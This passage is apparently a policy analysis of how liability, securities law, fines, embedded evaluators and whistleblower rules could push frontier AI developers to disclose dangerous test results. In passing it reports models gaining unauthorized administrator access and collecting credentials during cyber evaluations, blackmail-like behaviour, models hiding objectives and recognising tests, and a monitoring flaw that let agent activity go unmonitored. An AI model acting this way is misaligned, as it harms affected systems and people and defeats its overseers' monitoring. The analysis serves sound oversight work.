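Frontier developers are becoming directly subject to these rules. Section 11 applies to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC on October 26. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day, according to Anthropic (2026).

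Those shares cost investors about $81 billion, roughly the most they could recover under section 11. If the price fell 10% below $83 because the statement had omitted a required fact, the damages could reach $8.1 billion. That is more than 8,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Actual damages would probably be lower, because buyers would have to trace their shares to the offering, which gets harder once other shares are trading.

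Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, while its rival SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warned that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, that criminals might use AI to build weapons, and that advanced systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

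Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail.

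Anthropic also disclosed limits of its own testing. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, and it acknowledged that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

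This is more than an ordinary IPO filing would contain, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to liability. Anthropic had talked about catastrophic risk for years before it had public shareholders. Section 11 and the Alphabet case give a company a strong reason to describe actual break-ins instead of hypothetical ones, so they may explain the incident disclosures better than they explain the warnings about extinction.

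Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic considerably played down the danger to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both could be right, since the usual standard of candor in IPO filings is low. A long list of possible dangers protects a company from lawsuits without showing which are most likely, so a hospital's security staff would learn more from one detailed account of a break-in than from 90 pages of warnings.

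Anthropic has another reason to be careful with such statements. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company told investors its public comments about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". An admission that protects Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits could help a hospital suing the company prove that it knew of a danger.

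OpenAI may follow. It submitted a confidential S-1 in June 2026 without deciding when to sell shares (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company that files this way must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Before publication, the SEC's staff can ask for changes, but outsiders can't read the document.

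A listed company must report quarterly and must report certain events within days, but it has no general duty to announce every important fact immediately. The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents covers events that endanger a company's own systems or data. If a developer's agent escaped and attacked someone else's network, the rule might require the victim, but not the developer, to report the attack.

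### Harm that investors don't bear

Under securities law, materiality also depends only on whether information matters to investors. For an uncertain event, courts weigh its probability against its likely size, which resembles the Hand formula for negligence. But materiality counts only the event's effect on the company's value, while the Hand formula includes harm to everyone.

The table shows how far apart these can be for a hypothetical developer worth $500 billion that would have to pay for 20% of any harm its model caused, up to everything it owns. The first three rows leave out lost sales and new regulation.

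| Undisclosed danger | Expected harm to outsiders | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance of a $1 billion attack | $10 million | $2 million | 0.0004% |
| 1% chance of a $100 billion attack | $1 billion | $200 million | 0.04% |
| 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | $10 billion | $500 million | 0.1% |
| 50% chance that customers leave and the company loses a tenth of its value | $0 | $25 billion | 5% |

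An investor would certainly want to know that an AI developer is losing customers, but might not care about attacks that use its model. Even a catastrophe would barely affect the share price, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Evidence of a dangerous capability might raise the price if customers want that capability.

Larger companies can leave larger harms out of their disclosures. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of profit is immaterial, though the SEC's staff warns companies not to rely on it alone. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, and 5% of that is $5 billion, five times the property damage that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe.

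Investors do care about harm to outsiders when a disaster is big enough. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP told investors that about 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, although its own estimates ran as high as 146,000. It paid a $525 million penalty to settle the SEC's fraud charges. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A developer might therefore have to treat a severe test result as material to investors because of how governments would react. But BP misled investors after the explosion, and securities law gave it little reason to warn fishermen of the danger beforehand.

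Chakravorti argues that Anthropic should publish a "Public Risk Statement", in addition to its prospectus, about how its products could harm everyone else. He maintains a register of 103 AI risks and notes that the prospectus barely mentions some of them, such as workers losing skills because they rely on AI. Most of his examples are everyday harms rather than dangerous capabilities, but his objection applies to both.

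Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. These duties could make harm to outsiders more relevant to its disclosures than it would be at an ordinary company. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's reports have described its efforts more than its results. Delaware requires the company to give the report only to its stockholders, and only they can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so the hospital would have to buy shares to receive the report or bring such a suit.

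## Applying the rules to frontier AI

Suppose a developer tests a new model six weeks before release and finds that people with little training can use it to take over a simulated hospital network, and that its trained refusals rarely stop them. Telling the public would cost the developer $50 million, with $20 million from extra lawsuits and the rest from lost sales and delay. There is a 1% chance that somebody uses the model in a serious attack. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the victims can prove their case and that any hidden result comes out.

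| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom, and when | If no attack happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra damages for hiding the result | The result, if the extra damages are at least $10 billion | The public or an agency, before an attack | A silent developer pays nothing |
| Developer must prove it was careful | Evidence that favors it | The court and the victims' lawyers, after an attack | It discloses nothing |
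| Adverse inference | Results that the victims' lawyers request | Those lawyers, usually in confidence, after an attack | It discloses nothing |
| Full immunity after disclosure | The result, if an attack would cause at least $6 billion in damages | Whoever the statute names, before release | The warning is out, and victims have given up nothing |
| Fine that doesn't depend on harm | The result, if the fine is at least $100 million and audits catch half of all concealment | Whoever the statute names, by a deadline | A silent developer still pays if an audit catches it |

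Under these assumptions, immunity removes the $20 million in extra lawsuits, which lowers the cost of disclosure to $30 million. It also spares the developer the damages it would expect to pay if it stayed silent, which are 0.5% of the victims' losses (1% × 50%). Disclosure is therefore worthwhile for the developer only if those losses reach $6 billion.

Extra damages also give the developer a reason to disclose late. With a $10 billion sanction, the expected cost of a year of silence is $50 million. If the risk of an attack is the same every month, the expected cost of one month of silence is about $4 million. A developer that would earn more than that by launching without a warning would launch first and warn people afterward.

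In 99 cases out of 100 nobody attacks, and the first three rules then cost a silent developer nothing.

### Fines that don't depend on harm

A fine for missing a reporting deadline avoids this problem. If audits find concealment half the time, a $100 million fine gives concealment an expected cost of $50 million, whether or not anyone attacks a hospital. This is a hundredth of the extra damages that would be needed, and a large developer could pay it.

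| Law | Maximum fine | Largest disclosure cost it outweighs if audits catch half of all concealment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| New York and Illinois laws, from January 2027 | $3 million per repeat violation | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, for a company with €10 billion in turnover | €300 million | €150 million |

California's maximum fine is far too low. Even if the developer could report confidentially for only $5 million, the fine would have to be $10 million. The European maximum is high enough, but Article 55 doesn't require companies to publish evaluation results, so the Commission could fine the developer only if staying silent broke some other duty. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer than the state laws, since its fine of up to $2 million a day could reach $100 million after 50 days.

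Courts have imposed fines of this size before. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading brochure separately. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about the risks of its pelvic mesh. As in New York's suit over Paxil, the state didn't have to prove that the product had injured anyone in particular. But the company had misled people rather than only staying silent about the risks.

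The fine should run from the day the report was due, unlike fines under the drug trial law, which run from a later notice. The $100 million figure also depends on good audits. If audits catch only one case in ten, the fine must be $500 million.

### When the developer can't pay

Extra damages have no effect on a developer that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release, which adds $40 billion in expected damage to other people's property. Under negligence, a cautious developer again has a chance of escaping liability, and the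 company's lawyers can use this to argue for caution to its executives.

By the same reasoning, even partial relief from liability gives a developer a strong incentive to disclose when the potential disaster is very large. Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would take all of them, an expected loss of $5 billion. If disclosing the danger made the developer one percentage point less likely to be held liable if the catastrophe happened, that would be worth $50 million, enough to cover the cost of disclosure. The developer has this incentive only if its executives believe the 1% estimate.

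Ramakrishnan also worries about the period between a disaster and the court's judgment. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it may race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Fines for nondisclosure wouldn't do much to deter that developer, or a start-up with $20 million in the bank. A government with the power to stop a release can still influence such companies. It could also require insurance, and insurers would want to see the test results, but they might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

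### What the statute would have to specify

Developers should have to file a report within a fixed time after each required test, whatever the result, so that they gain nothing by stopping just below a threshold.

The statute also has to specify when tests are due. Testing at release is too late if the company's own staff already use the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists events that could prompt a new outside review, and most of them would also suit a testing duty. They include a large increase in a model's capabilities, access to more tools, weaker monitoring and the failure of a safety control. Outsiders can't see most of these events, so the developer would have to report them honestly.

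Specifying the tests is harder. Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that SB 53 and the AI Act call for risk assessments but leave the method largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the risk of a reactor accident by tracing how pumps, valves and operators could fail and combining the probabilities. This method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose model.

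A statute would therefore be more useful if it required measurements instead of the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody could check. For the cyber test, these would include how often the model took over a standard set of networks with its safeguards on and off, how many attempts it had, and what tools and computing power the evaluators gave it. The developer would keep a log of every run, including abandoned ones, so that an auditor could tell whether the report left any out. An agency would need the power to update these requirements. SB 53 lacks such requirements, and according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), xAI complies with it by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms.

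Different recipients need different parts of the result. Companies that supply hospital software need to know which flaws the model exploited so they can fix them. The regulator needs the scores, the transcripts and the test conditions. The public needs to know that the model can attack hospital networks and whether the safeguards work, but publishing the method would help attackers. Jackson and colleagues also favor this kind of tiered disclosure. In Ding's model, it has the further advantage that confidential reports are less likely to make rivals speed up.

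The public version can come later. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar delay could work here if the law set its length. But the agency must pass the warning on to hospitals and software makers quickly.

The developer may call the whole report a trade secret. That claim would be strong for its training methods but weak for the result that the model took over the network in 14 of 20 attempts. Rivals could learn something about the developer's progress from that number, but very little about how to copy it. The regulator could receive everything and decide disputes about the public version. Victims should still be able to get the original results from the developer in a lawsuit. Otherwise, the developer could hide evidence from them by reporting it to the government.

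The statute also needs a fine for skipping a required test, though this fine can be smaller because the developer doesn't know before testing what it will find. If there is a 20% chance of bad news that costs $50 million to disclose, and the test itself costs $2 million, the developer expects testing to cost at most $12 million. A fine slightly above that is enough, provided that everyone can see whether the developer ran the test.

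Finally, honest developers will make mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A $100 million fine for such an error would punish a developer for the limits of its tests and weaken the incentive to disclose. If 5% of honest reports led to the full fine, reporting would cost $5 million more on average, and the fine would have to rise to about $111 million to restore the incentive.

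A sensible defense would excuse a developer that ran the required tests, kept the logs, and corrected its report within, say, 21 days of discovering the error, the deadline in the EPA's audit policy. The developer should have to prove all of this. The defense should apply only to the fine, so a hospital could still sue for its losses. A vaguer defense for "reasonable" testing would again leave courts to judge whether a test was good enough.

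### Internal models, open weights and foreign developers

Many outside evaluations happen because a company plans to release a model, so they can miss models that only its own staff use. Product liability generally doesn't cover those models either, and nobody can bring a negligence claim until one has hurt someone. A reporting duty should therefore apply when a developer starts using a model widely inside the company.

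The developer should also keep results from earlier versions of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of the model mentioning, in its written reasoning, that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model that recognizes tests may behave better in them, so a reassuring result for the final version can be misleading if earlier versions behaved worse.

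With open weights, the deadline has to fall before release, because the developer can't recall the model or monitor how people use it. Confidentiality is also less useful, because anyone can repeat the cyber test once the weights are public. Software makers therefore need time to fix the flaws before release. The required test should also cover a version of the model that the developer has retrained to ignore its safeguards, since some users will do this within days.

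Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. A fine means little to a company with no money or staff in the country that imposes it, and foreign courts usually won't collect another government's penalties. The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there, and its revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people sue an importer or representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. An American law could similarly require cloud companies to obtain test results for any foreign model they host, or to run the tests themselves. Such a law wouldn't cover people who download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

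### Evaluators inside the company

All of these calculations depend on the chance that someone discovers the concealment. An outsider can find a dangerous capability by testing the finished model, but learning whether the developer already knew about it requires reading the developer's records and questioning its staff.

Evaluators did this for the first time in March 2026. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws METR found. The system used labels to select which activity to monitor, and changing one software setting mislabeled an agent's activity, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

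METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had less success getting access, and couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report except an agreed description of its scope and terms.

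Both companies have since made broader agreements. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier proposed allowing redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other companies' confidential information, but not for findings that are merely unfavorable. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

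In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. How much the evaluators can publish therefore depends on what counts as confidential, since an unpublished test result is confidential by definition. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and say whether redactions affect their conclusions. This would at least help readers tell when something important was missing.

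Giving evaluators regular access lowers the fine needed to deter concealment. Suppose they have a one-in-six chance of finding a hidden cyber result at each quarterly visit. With one visit, the fine would have to be $300 million to make concealment unprofitable. With four, the chance of discovery rises to about 52%, and a fine of $97 million is enough.

However, Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to concentrate on how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether models are aligned. An evaluator with that assignment might never open the file on attacks against hospitals. To make concealment risky, evaluators should also compare the developer's evaluation logs with its reports to the government, and they must be free to report any discrepancy. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns first to a senior safety official, then to the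 board, and to a government body if neither responds adequately.

Giving evaluators access can increase a company's legal risk, since a court may order the evaluators to hand over what they learn. As long as access is voluntary, careful companies take this risk while others avoid it. Some companies might respond by narrowing the evaluators' access. A law that required access from every large developer, or imposed extra damages on those that refused it, would remove much of the careful companies' disadvantage. It would also prevent a company from ending access when the findings became embarrassing.

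### Employees who report dangers

Employees already know what evaluators have to search for. If ten people have seen the cyber result and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Together with the quarterly visits, employee reports raise the chance of discovery to about 71% and lower the necessary fine to $70 million.

SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the result would have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. Bullock criticizes the draft Great American AI Act for similarly protecting only employees who report violations of federal law, because legal AI development could also create serious dangers. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection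 Act, which would also protect reports to the government of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

A statutory duty to report the result would reduce this gap, because hiding the result would be illegal. Congress could also pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, or $10 million to $30 million of a $100 million fine. A payment that large might persuade an employee to risk a career in a small industry. But companies might respond by showing alarming results to fewer people, leaving out some who could have helped fix the problem.

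Evaluators need similar protection. They usually sign confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues suggest these should explicitly preserve any whistleblowing rights evaluators have.

### Federal bills and state liability law

Most of the rules an injured hospital could use are state law, and Congress could override them. Small differences in a federal statute's wording can determine whether injured people can still sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also barred a patient's negligence claim, because a duty that courts enforce through damages is a requirement too. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat motor without a propeller guard, because the statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved common-law claims.

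Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that the government could block unsafe models and that companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. Such a request would work like a shifted burden of production, except that it would apply before any harm occurred.

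The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as using AI to design biological or nuclear weapons. Nobody had published the text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it isn't clear whether those laws would include negligence claims or whether the risks would include cyberattacks. The hospital's case would become easier if state courts could use the federal duty as a standard of care, but the hospital might have no case if the duty replaced state law and only the government could enforce it.

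The senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, and Maria Cantwell wants the national laboratories to do the testing. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) expected difficult negotiations but still considered the bill the most likely route to federal action in 2026. Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

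Anthropic circulated its own draft, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws but leave child safety laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This restriction concerns suspensions, so the hospital might still be able to sue for damages. But California's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction as well as penalties, and a court might have to refuse any order that suspended a model on those grounds.

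Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department couldn't set standards for them. Bullock expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

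There is a reasonable argument for involving a court, which could prevent arbitrary decisions like the one the Trump administration made on June 12. Without giving Anthropic a hearing first, it used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. But the draft seems to go much further than preventing such decisions requires. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape their test environments. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

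The Great American AI Act draft would preserve common-law remedies, so the hospital could still sue for negligence. But for three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The draft defines development to include evaluating a model before deployment to decide whether it meets safety or capability thresholds. The override could therefore easily cover a state law that imposed extra damages on AI developers for hiding those evaluations, or one that set a special burden of proof. The hospital would probably keep ordinary tort law, but states couldn't add rules that give developers a stronger reason to disclose.

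Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety reports and license auditors, which states would struggle to do equally well. He also thinks serious regulation of AI will eventually have to come from the federal government, which should start building the expertise now. But he opposes the draft as written because it would block stronger state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a modest federal law could remain in place long after the risks required a stronger one. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if they replaced only the equivalent state rules.

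States probably couldn't avoid the restriction by rewording their laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. Bullock expects courts to judge state AI laws by their effects too. A rule that penalized every manufacturer for hiding dangerous test results would have a better chance of surviving because the draft exempts generally applicable laws, but the makers of cars, drugs and chemicals would also have a reason to oppose it.
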